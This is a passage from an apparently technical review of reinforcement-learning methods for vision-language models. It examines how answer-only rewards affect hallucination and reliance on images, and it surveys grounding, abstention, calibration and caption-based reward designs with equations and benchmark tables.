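| She is on a bench, so she is sitting | no | 1 | 0.82 |
| Her knees are bent, so she is standing | yes | 0 | −1.22 |
| She is leaning on a wall, so she is standing | no | 0 | −1.22 |

The response with the bench gets the same advantage as the two accurate ones, so the update reinforces it just as strongly. The fourth response describes the picture correctly and makes a mistake only at the end, but the update also makes its correct description less likely.

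A short calculation shows when this happens. Take a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the average reward as the baseline $b$. For a given question, responses that contain some detail $d$ beat the baseline on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[r - b \mid d] = P(\text{correct} \mid d) - P(\text{correct})$$

So training favours an invented detail whenever responses that contain it are correct more often than those without it. For the bench, the calculation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

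The same equation also gives a reason to use answer rewards. On many other questions, an invented bench would lead to a wrong answer, and the update would discourage inventing it. If the questions depend on the picture, a model that misreads pictures will lose points, so training should make it read them better. That pressure is weak if the model can often answer from the question's wording alone. In either case, training does not consistently correct errors in details that don't affect the answer.

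### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with their base models, which were versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL. The reasoning models all did worse than their base models on five tests of perception and hallucination, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of training the reasoning models on four of the tests. The base models scored highest, models further trained with only reinforcement learning came next, and models given supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning scored lowest.

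The reasoning model they examined gave less attention weight to the image than its base model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the instruction. When they made the model reason for longer, the weight on the image fell further.

To vary the length, they averaged the model's internal states over long responses and over short ones, took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the states as the model wrote. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. The best length was longer for MathVista than for the hallucination test MMHal-Bench, where short or moderate reasoning worked best. Keeping the reasoning format but leaving it empty lowered accuracy on both reasoning and perception tasks, so some reasoning helped these models with both.

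Liu and colleagues also built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions. The lengths below are the average number of tokens per response to the perception questions.

| Model | Training | Perception (%) | Reasoning (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMM-R1 3B | RL only | 48.7 | 43.8 | 122 |
| Curr-ReFT 3B | supervised, then RL | 50.6 | 42.5 | 134 |
| Ocean-R1 3B | RL only | 52.8 | 45.6 | 131 |
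| R1-OneVision 7B | supervised, then RL | 55.7 | 44.2 | 163 |
| OpenVLThinker 7B | supervised, then RL | 59.2 | 48.9 | 188 |
| MM-R1 7B | RL only | 60.3 | 54.0 | 140 |
| MM-Eureka 7B | RL only | 62.0 | 54.0 | 140 |
| Ocean-R1 7B | RL only | 62.3 | 51.8 | 90 |
| ThinkLite-VL 7B | RL only | 63.3 | 50.4 | 110 |

The four 7B models trained with only reinforcement learning averaged 62.0% on perception, while the two with a supervised stage averaged 57.5%. This pattern does not hold at 3B, where the one model with a supervised stage scored between the other two.

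The benchmark's summary score, RH-AUC, is the area under a curve of perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy as the length changes. It doesn't measure a model's overall accuracy. For example, OpenVLThinker scores lower than ThinkLite-VL on both halves of the benchmark but has a slightly higher RH-AUC (0.54 against 0.52).

The main weakness of the comparison is that different teams trained these models on different data, from 6,000 mathematics questions to more than 150,000 mixed examples. Liu and colleagues did not retrain any of the models, and they call their conclusions observational. R1-OneVision's low scores may come from the solutions it imitated rather than the order of its training stages. Xiao and colleagues found that R1-OneVision's responses to geometry problems were about twice as long as its base model's, and that it did worse on the easy problems (69.5% against 72.7%).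 They report that reinforcement learning alone changes response length on visual questions by only −20% to +10%, whereas in text-only models it tends to produce much longer reasoning.

### One model before and after training

A reasoning model also differs from its base model in that it reasons before answering, which the base model may not do. *NoisyRollout* (2025) reports results that separate the effect of reasoning first from the effect of training. The results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions built around illusions and misleading expectations. Before GRPO training, the model scored 71.2% when it answered directly but only 64.6% when prompted to reason first. After plain GRPO, it scored 69.8% with reasoning.

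GRPO scored 5.2 points above the untrained model when that model reasoned first, but 1.4 points below it when it answered directly. If Liu and colleagues' base models answered directly, some of the gap they found was caused by reasoning before answering, not by the reward. Still, for someone who only wants yes/no answers about pictures, the untrained model answering directly was the better choice.

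In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report scores for three models before and after training, including scores on free descriptions. They rewarded only correctness and trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers without a useful mix of right and wrong ones.

| Model | HallusionBench (%) | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.2 → 67.7 | 36.8 → 34.2 |
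| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.5 → 69.8 | 33.4 → 30.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.0 → 69.3 | 29.6 → 28.8 |

Hallucination fell in five of the six comparisons, which counts against the view that answer rewards always make it worse. But the CHAIR results are weak evidence. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test captions, so the falls would be 13, 15 and 4 captions. The comparison also has no recall score, so the models may simply have mentioned fewer objects.

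The training questions matter even more. Pang and colleagues trained on their own dataset of 2,728 items, many of which require the model to spot or correct a false claim about a picture. Their results show that an answer reward can reduce hallucination when the questions are about hallucination, but not whether it does so when the questions are about geometry, as in most of the work on reasoning models.

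Pang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people can catch the errors that remain after training. Volunteers had 20 seconds to judge each claim in the dataset, and the researchers called a false claim obvious if at least four in five people caught it and elusive if most people missed it or took a long time. Training LLaVA-OneVision removed 58% of its errors on questions about obvious hallucinations but only 36% on those about elusive ones. Ten people then examined 100 false sentences from the model's descriptions before training and 100 from after. They caught 70% of the first set and 60% of the second. With so few sentences, the difference could be due to chance, but it would be expected if training mostly removes errors that are easy to catch.

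Their remedy is to make some wrong answers cost more. If a share $a$ of people judged the claim correctly, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\kappa\,(1-a) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where the training program adjusts $\kappa$ as it goes. In ordinary GRPO this would do nothing. All the right answers to a question get one reward and all the wrong ones another, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages however far apart the two are. Pang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean and skip the division. With this reward, people caught 77% of the false sentences, and the model's accuracy on elusive hallucinations rose from 57% to 65%. CHAIRs hardly changed (28.2%).

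### Training on blank and unrelated pictures

The case for answer rewards depended on the assumption that answering the questions requires the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL separately on four versions of the Geometry3K training set, which has 2,100 geometry problems. One version was unchanged, one had blank images, one paired each problem with a random image from the dataset, and one kept the images but removed the conditions and questions from the text. They then tested every model with the proper images and text. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics tests.

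| Training data | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

The 7B model gained about as much from blank images as from real ones. It gained slightly more from random images, but that 0.7-point lead could well be chance. The 3B model gained 5.0 points from real images and 2.5 from blank ones, so the pictures did contribute to the smaller model's improvement.

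Even without the figures, geometry problems give GRPO some correct answers to reinforce. The 7B model already got 9.7% of them right with blank images. If every problem had that chance of success, about 40% of groups of five responses would contain at least one right answer, since $1 - 0.903^5 \approx 0.40$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these lucky responses contain sound reasoning about invented figures, and that the model learns the reasoning.

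The results by question type support this. On MathVerse, one of the four tests, normal GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on questions where the text carries most of the information, but by only 1.7 points on questions where the picture does.

All four tests in the experiment are mathematical, so a model can improve on them by getting better at algebra. The team also trained on CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes, and again found little difference between real and blank images (51.93% and 52.37% for the 7B model), but it used the same mathematical tests. The experiment shows that a higher score after training need not come from better perception. The team didn't count false statements about the pictures, so the results don't show that the trained models hallucinate more.

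Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, with three random seeds for each condition of the 3B model, and got a similar result. Training on real images raised accuracy on Geometry3K by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training on plain grey images gave 52% of that gain at 3B and 78% at 7B.

They also tested what the 3B models had learned to do with a picture, using pairs of images that differ in one visual fact but share the same question. A pair counted only if the model answered correctly for both images, so a model that ignored the picture and gave the same answer twice would score zero. Scores for reading a value at a marked place rose by about 14 points, whether the training images were real or grey. Scores for finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates barely changed with real images (up 1.8 points) and fell slightly with grey ones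 (down 2.8).

Ye and colleagues also trained the 3B model for longer, in two 400-step runs with real images, this time updating the image encoder as well. Its accuracy on Geometry3K reached 43.6% and 45.3%, but its score on finding named points fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3%, a decline that the benchmark accuracy alone would not have revealed. The 7B model improved slightly on the same task, by 3.5 points, in a shorter run with the encoder frozen, so the decline does not always occur.

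The trained models still use images to answer questions, even if they learned nothing from images during reinforcement learning. In both studies, accuracy dropped steeply when the researchers removed the images at test time, from 53.5% to 30.7% for Zhang and colleagues' normally trained 7B model.

### How far visual tests depend on the picture

If a model can answer a training question from its wording alone, it can earn the reward without using the picture. The blank-image results from Asadi and colleagues suggest that such questions are common, at least in the benchmarks used for testing. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini, all from 2025. On individual benchmarks, accuracy without the images was 60% to 99% of normal accuracy, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range. They did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so the results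 cannot show that answer rewards caused the models to answer without the images.

A common way to find questions that don't need the image is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when Asadi and colleagues did this than when they left the image out without comment. The check may therefore miss many questions that a model can answer without the image. When models weren't told that the image was missing, they rarely pointed it out. On 200 questions about missing pictures, the tested models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average.

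Lucky guesses inflate the share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images. On four-option questions, a model that scores 50% with pictures and 40% without keeps 80% of its accuracy. But guessing would give 25%, so it keeps only 15 of the 25 points that it scored above chance, or 60%. Ye and colleagues propose this correction:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with images and $c$ is the accuracy from guessing. For the untrained 3B model, two benchmarks looked alike before the correction, at 0.83 for BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 for MathVerse. After it, they came out at 0.27 and 0.66. So BLINK depends on its pictures much more than MathVerse does, and MathVerse is one of the tests most often used to show that answer rewards work.

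Asadi and colleagues' own remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of three benchmarks, and scores on the remaining questions were much lower. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that the method is biased. It keeps only questions that the models got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats those answers when given the image will score below chance. As Asadi and colleagues say, the cleaned scores are useful for comparing those models with one another but not as absolute measures.

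### Questions that require the picture

Ye and colleagues then designed training questions that a model cannot answer without looking at the picture. Each picture shows 8 or 12 labelled points on a grid. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, without naming the point. The lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one picture and at (6, −1) in the paired picture, so the same question has different answers. As usual, half the reward is for a correct answer and half is for the format.

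On pictures with 20 points, more than in its training data, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 training steps. Training on grey images now produced almost no improvement. After 30 steps, models trained on real images were 35 percentage points ahead of those trained on grey ones, averaged over four seeds. The improvement also carried over to the earlier task of finding named points, where the score rose from 76.8% to 94.8%.

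In a further experiment, the effect was much weaker when Ye and colleagues kept the pictures but added to the prompt a caption from which the model could work out the answer. The model earned as much reward as before, but after 30 steps it had gained only 12 points on the test without captions, compared with 32 for ordinary training.

This is the best evidence so far that answer rewards can improve grounding, and it supports the condition in the equation above that the question has to depend on the picture. But it comes from plots of points, and nobody has yet shown the same with photographs. Training on these questions alone also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture with one third of the new questions avoided that loss and kept more than 80% of the gain.

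Something similar may explain the most favourable result on video. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 questions about first-person videos of people working in kitchens. The model must choose the person's next action, and the wrong options are other actions from the same video, so the wording should reveal less about the correct answer.

| Training | Familiar kitchens (%) | New kitchens (%) | New kinds of task (%) |
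|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.2 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 |
| GRPO with a consistency bonus | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that GRPO mainly improves perception, not reasoning. In their example, the fine-tuned model described a golf ball being hit from a tee, which doesn't happen in the video, while the GRPO model gave more attention to the ball on the tee. The accuracy gains are well supported, but the evidence for the explanation is attention maps and a case study. They didn't count hallucinations. They also didn't train on blank videos, so some of the gain could come from learning which actions usually follow others.

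Their attention result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models attend less to the image. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, suggest a way to reconcile the two. They studied three model families whose training stages are all public. In all three, reinforcement learning increased attention from the reasoning to the image, mostly in the later layers, compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues compared their reasoning models with the original base model. Both results would hold if supervised fine-tuning on long written solutions reduces attention to the image and reinforcement learning restores only part of it. That would also fit the ranking in which models with a supervised stage did worst.

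More attention did not reliably come with better vision. Li and colleagues counted the questions that a model answers correctly with the image but wrongly with a black image in its place, and this score did not rise steadily from the base model through the two stages of training. However, this strict measure can understate how well a model sees. If a model answers 60 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those without it too, it scores 40. If training raises these numbers to 65 and 30, the score drops to 35, even though the model may see just as well as before.

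Chen and colleagues also found that the answer often doesn't follow from the reasoning. After GRPO, the reasoning supported the final answer in only 57.9% of responses, according to GPT-4.1. In the golf example, the model's reasoning suggested moving the ball to the tee, but its answer was to hit the ball with the club. This makes the reward even less able to discourage false statements in the reasoning, because they don't lower the reward if the answer doesn't depend on them.

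Removing the KL penalty raised consistency to 70.0% and improved accuracy. GRPO-CARE also adds a bonus for responses that are both correct and consistent. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the probability of the answer given the question, the video and the reasoning. A correct response gets the bonus if this probability is high compared with that of the other correct responses in its group. Consistency rose to 82.4%, and accuracy was the highest in the table. But the bonus rewards reasoning that leads to the answer, whether or not the reasoning is true. For example, "She is on a bench, so she is sitting" could still get the full bonus even if the video shows no bench.

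## From 2025: adding rewards for visual evidence and for admitting uncertainty

A reward based only on the answer key gives full credit to a response that reaches the right answer, even if it describes a bench that isn't in the image. It also gives a model no incentive to express uncertainty, because a wrong guess is penalised no more than "I am not sure". Researchers have since added reward terms to address both problems.

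### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, first tested the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked solutions to questions about where things are in a picture, then applied GRPO with these rewards. Over 1,000 steps, average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7% to about 65%, but the share of responses whose reasoning did not support the final answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%.

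A judging model also checked each sentence of the reasoning that described the picture, and on average it found 72.7% of them accurate. The trained model therefore still made many false statements. There is no matching score from before reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that training increased them.

Faithful GRPO adds three scores:

- Consistency is 1 if a text-only judge finds that the answer follows from the reasoning, and 0 otherwise.
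- Semantic grounding is the share of visual sentences that a judge with access to the image marks as correct.
- Spatial grounding measures how well the boxes that the model places around objects match annotated ones, where annotations exist.

The first two apply only to responses with correct answers. Otherwise a model could earn them with accurate descriptions that lead to wrong answers.

Simply adding the consistency and box scores to the reward cut inconsistency to 4.2%, with accuracy about the same (65.0%). Multiplying them in lowered accuracy to 63.5% and left inconsistency at 19.6%. Kancheti and colleagues instead set a target for each score, such as 0.95 for consistency and semantic grounding. They normalise each score separately within the group and combine the results:

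$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C A_C + \lambda_S A_S + \lambda_G A_G$$

After each batch, the program adjusts every weight according to how far the batch average $\bar c_k$ is from its target $\tau_k$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k)$$

The weights stay between 0 and 5. If semantic grounding averages 0.75, its weight rises by 0.01. The weight starts to fall once the average passes 0.95.

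In the earlier example, three of five responses correctly said that the woman was sitting, and each had an advantage of 0.82. Suppose the judge gives the two accurate ones a grounding score of 1 and the one with the bench a 0. Normalised among the three, these scores become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Adding them to the original advantages with a weight of 1 gives the accurate responses about 1.5 and the one with the bench about −0.6, so training now discourages that response.

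On the seven benchmarks, semantic grounding rose from 72.7% to 86.0% and inconsistency fell from 26.1% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.2%, with more than half of the gain coming from one benchmark, MindCube. The consistency constraint alone reached 66.2% accuracy, so much of the improvement did not depend on the grounding scores.

The grounding gain is on the same measure that the reward used. Kancheti and colleagues trained with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge and tested with GPT-5.4, so the gain doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge. However, they did not run a separate hallucination test, and the agreement figure they report (a kappa of 0.997) is for scoring final answers, not descriptions. A judge can also misread the picture. And because the score is a share of the visual sentences, a model could raise it by describing less and mentioning only what is obvious.

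Other methods reward the model for pointing to the right part of the image, but that does not guarantee that its answer follows from its reasoning. TreeVGR, whose reward includes box overlap, scored 81.9% on semantic grounding in the same tests, yet 26.0% of its responses were inconsistent.

### Rewarding a caption written before the answer

In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) have the model write a plan and a caption before it reasons and answers. A separate language model then reads the caption and the question, without the image. If it answers correctly, the caption receives a reward.

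They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way and tested it on POPE, VideoHallucer (which measures hallucination about videos) and MMVU (expert-level questions about videos).

| Training | VideoHallucer | POPE | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 | 57.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 62.1 |
| Full method without the caption | 47.6 | 85.2 | 62.6 |
| Full method without the caption reward | 48.6 | 86.6 | 63.3 |
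| Full method | 50.8 | 88.7 | 65.6 |

Neither hallucination test was part of the reward, so gains on them are better evidence of improved grounding than a higher score from the training judge. The caption reward added about two points on each test, and accuracy on MMVU rose too. But the caption reward accounts for less than half of the gap between plain GRPO and the full method. The full method also trains only on questions that the model gets right some of the time, and it adds a loss meant to stop an update on one question from disturbing the answers to others.

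The text-only model can't check whether the caption is true. "A woman sits on a bench with a phone" is enough to answer whether she is sitting, so it earns the same reward as a caption without the bench, whether or not the image shows one. If the wording of the question gives the answer away, almost any caption will earn the reward. Pan and colleagues did not count false statements in the captions.

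### Penalising reasoning that stays the same without the picture

The blank-image test can also be part of the reward. *ProSR* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) samples eight responses to each training question as usual, plus one with a blank image of the same size. If a response gives the same answer as the blank-image response, whether right or wrong, *ProSR* compares how the model's uncertainty changed over the course of each response.

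They measure uncertainty at each token by its entropy, which is low when one next token has nearly all the probability. They stretch or shrink both series of entropies to the same length and scale each to add up to 1, giving $z$ and $z^{\varnothing}$. The similarity and the penalty are

$$s = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |z_t - z^{\varnothing}_t|, \qquad \text{penalty} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - 0.4}{0.6}\right)$$

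For example, a similarity of 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.5. This penalty has a weight of 0.1, so the response loses 0.05 points, compared with the 1 point it gets for a correct answer. A second penalty applies when uncertainty rises again towards the end of the reasoning.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on spatial questions. The accuracy column shows the average over five benchmarks, while the two columns on the right show results on 480 questions drawn from the same pool as the training data.

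| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with blank images (%) | Same answer with and without the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.8 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| Then plain GRPO | 64.0 | 53.5 | 57.9 |
| Then GRPO with the blank-image penalty | 67.1 | – | 43.8 |
| Then GRPO with both penalties (ProSR) | 69.3 | 32.1 | 33.8 |

Plain GRPO raised accuracy with blank images by almost 17 points, so the model had learned to answer many of these questions without using the image. ProSR reversed this. The reward did not include blank-image accuracy, but the penalty is closely related to it, and a model could lower that accuracy just by responding differently to blank images. The rise in accuracy with real images is stronger evidence, because responding differently to blank images would not produce it.

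The method never checks whether a statement is true. The model is not penalised if it invents a bench when it sees the photograph but answers "standing" when the image is blank. It can also be penalised when its guess from a blank image happens to match a well-founded answer. Li and colleagues describe their measures as practical proxies for grounding, and they did not count false statements.

### Matching reference steps

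Where reference solutions exist, the reward can compare the model's steps with them. In *H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026), each step consists of a smaller question, its answer and a box around the evidence. The similarity between a model's step and a reference step is the average of three numbers, namely the similarity of the two questions, the similarity of the two answers, and the overlap of the boxes. Overlap here is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. (Where the reference has no box, only the first two count.)

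The steps may come in a different order from the reference, so the program finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It divides that total by the number of steps in the longer solution, so missing or extra steps lower the score $S$. Apart from a small format term, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ S - 0.5) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

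Suppose every step has a question similarity of 0.9, an answer similarity of 0.8 and a box overlap of 0.4. Then $S$ is 0.7 and a correct answer earns a reward of 0.2. If the boxes miss the evidence completely, $S$ is still 0.57 and the reward is 0.07. Well-worded steps can therefore earn some reward even when they point to the wrong part of the picture.

Peh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B. H-GRPO+ is a version that first compares the steps in a fixed order and then allows any order.

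| Training | CV-Bench accuracy (%) | CV-Bench box overlap | EmbSpatial accuracy (%) | EmbSpatial box overlap | RoboSpatial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 69.0 | 0.26 | 49.0 | 0.28 | 69.4 |
| H-GRPO without the box term | 69.2 | 0.26 | 49.0 | 0.28 | 72.2 |
| H-GRPO | 69.3 | 0.28 | 51.5 | 0.31 | 70.8 |
| H-GRPO+ | 69.8 | 0.29 | 52.3 | 0.32 | 67.8 |

The boxes improved only slightly, and better boxes did not always lead to more accurate answers. On RoboSpatial, H-GRPO+ had the best boxes overall but the lowest accuracy of the four, while the version with no reward for boxes was the most accurate.

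Because the reward included box overlap, Peh and colleagues also ran a test that was not part of the reward. They covered the regions that H-GRPO+ had marked and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell by 11 to 20 points, which shows that the regions contained useful information. They did not run the test on the model trained with plain GRPO, so it doesn't show that the new reward made the model rely more on the evidence. Covering the relevant objects would probably reduce the accuracy of any model that uses the picture.

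Models also wrote the 10,000 reference solutions, and three annotators checked a random 100 of them. If a reference describes a picture wrongly, answers that repeat the mistake get a higher reward.

### When a guess pays

All these methods still give the model nothing for declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is better than abstaining when

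$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. With $c = 3$, it should be at least 75% sure. With $c = 0$, which is the usual answer reward, it should always guess.

The same effect occurs in GRPO. Suppose that, of five responses to one question, two are right, two are wrong and one is "I am not sure". With $c = 0$, the abstention and the wrong answers all get an advantage of −0.82, so training discourages them equally. With $c = 1$, the right answers get 1.12, the abstention 0 and the wrong answers −1.12. In text-only experiments, *TruthRL* (2025) found that the usual reward soon reduced abstention to almost nothing, while the version with $c = 1$ preserved it.

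The penalty works only if the model sometimes abstains. In a group with no abstentions, the size of the penalty makes no difference because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it out, which is also why Pang and colleagues had to skip that division. Some supervised training on abstention can help, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that it can make text models abstain more often when they should.

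Too much abstention is also a problem. If every response in a group abstains, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and proposes rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately instead.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and let $v$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common reward is

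$$r = v - (q - v)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is $2pq - q^2$, which is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. This maximum is $p^2$, so becoming more accurate also raises the reward.

This reward is closely related to the abstention threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging over all possible thresholds. For a threshold $t$, the penalty is $c = t/(1-t)$. Multiplying the rewards by $1-t$ keeps them bounded, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, or $v - t$ in both cases. A model with confidence $q$ answers only when $t$ is below $q$, which gives

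$$\int_0^q (v - t)\,dt = qv - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[v - (q-v)^2\right]$$

The last step uses $v^2 = v$. A confidence reward therefore trains the model for every threshold at once, and users can later choose how sure the model must be before it answers.

The separate point for a correct answer is essential. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a text model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy on medium-difficulty questions fell to zero. The model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. When the reward also included a point for a correct answer, accuracy was 63%.

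Researchers usually report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins (*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The model that was always wrong had an ECE of 0.005, close to perfect, so ECE means little unless accuracy is reported too.

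*EmoCaliber* (2025), a model that names the emotion a picture conveys, is an early example with images. It replaces the Brier score with a logarithmic reward, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

When a model answers a question about a picture, low confidence can mean that it can't see something clearly or that it is unsure of its reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) has the model give separate confidences for vision and reasoning and combines them with a harmonic mean, so 0.3 for vision and 0.9 for reasoning give 0.45. The Brier term compares the combined confidence with whether the answer was right.

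The data contains no correct values for visual confidence, so Xiao and colleagues estimate a target for it. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the model's word probabilities change. The target is high if the probabilities change a lot and the model was sure of its words with the full image.

Across 13 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 72.7% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098, compared with 70.4% and 0.167 for the strongest rival method. The 8B model improved similarly. These results show better answers and better calibration, but they don't directly measure false statements about the image. The target can also miss confident misreadings, since a model may depend heavily on the image and still mistake a wall for a bench. Xiao and colleagues scale the target relative to the other responses in the batch, so it ranks responses by apparent certainty and does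 not estimate how likely each description is to be true.

### Abstaining on questions about pictures

*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence reward with a reward for abstaining. The model writes eight responses to each question. If most are wrong and fewer than 40% are right, the question counts as uncertain, and "I am not sure" earns 0.25 points after weighting. On other questions, the same response loses 0.15. Ignoring the smaller terms, a well-calibrated answer earns 0.09 on average if it has a 30% chance of being right and 0.36 if it has a 60% chance, so abstaining is better in the first case and answering is better in the second.

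At test time, when confidence is below 0.5, SAVOR also crops the part of the image that the model attended to most and queries the model again. If confidence is still low, the model abstains. Ding and colleagues tested SAVOR's components separately on InternVL3-8B.

| Version | POPE F1 | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.2 | 71.5 | 3.65 | 0.175 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.9 | 78.2 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
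| SAVOR | 92.4 | 80.5 | 4.85 | 0.085 |
| SAVOR without the calibration reward | 91.8 | 80.1 | 4.82 | 0.268 |
| SAVOR without the abstention reward | 92.3 | 80.2 | 4.35 | 0.088 |
| SAVOR without the second look | 90.5 | 78.6 | 4.62 | 0.085 |

Plain GRPO made the model more accurate but more overconfident. The calibration reward corrected the overconfidence but had little effect on the hallucination scores. Without the second look, those scores were about the same as for plain GRPO, so most of SAVOR's advantage on them came from checking the image again at test time. The reward scored yes/no answers as POPE does and open answers much as AMBER does, though on different questions, so only MMHal-Bench measures hallucination in a way the reward did not. Scores on general tests of ability barely changed.

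The abstention reward helped mainly on MMHal-Bench, where Ding and colleagues note that "unknown" is the right answer to many questions. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't mean that the model reads images more accurately, and they do not report how often it abstained. They also define uncertainty by the model's own success rate, so a clear photograph counts as uncertain if the model usually misreads it, and a question that the picture cannot answer counts as answerable if the model usually guesses right.

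Separate tests suggest that models need some training of this kind. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) changed answerable questions so that the evidence was missing or inadequate. Three leading vision-language models rarely abstained under ordinary prompts. They did better with absent evidence than with degraded or contradictory evidence, which they tried to reconcile.

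Artificial changes like these can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined an earlier benchmark that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier given only the image correctly predicted whether the question was answerable more than 99% of the time. A model rewarded for abstaining on such questions could learn to look for blank cells instead of checking whether the picture contains the answer. The paper's own benchmark therefore uses unedited photographs, with questions about things they don't show.

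## From 2025: rewarding captions that let a text-only model answer questions

Pan and colleagues rewarded a caption if a language model could answer a question from it, but their model also had to answer the question itself. In *CapRL* (September 2025), Xing, Dong and colleagues had already made this test the whole reward and applied it to ordinary descriptions, which have no answer key. They reasoned that a good caption should be able to replace its image. If a model can answer questions about an image from the caption alone, the caption must contain the relevant facts.

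Captions leave out much of what models can see. For *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 50 multiple-choice questions for each of 657 images. When a language model answered from a leading proprietary model's caption, accuracy was 9 to 16 points lower than when the proprietary model answered from the image. For open models, the gap was 11 to 32 points.

### How CapRL scores a caption

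CapRL trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. For each image:

1. The model samples several captions.
2. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, receives a caption and a multiple-choice question about the image, with the options in random order.
3. A program checks the chosen option against the answer key.
4. The program repeats this for $N$ randomly drawn questions, and the share of correct answers is the caption's reward.

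With $M(c, q)$ for the text-only model's answer to question $q$ given caption $c$, and $a_k$ for the right answer to $q_k$, the reward is

$$r(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M(c, \mathrm{shuffle}(q_k)) = a_k\big]$$

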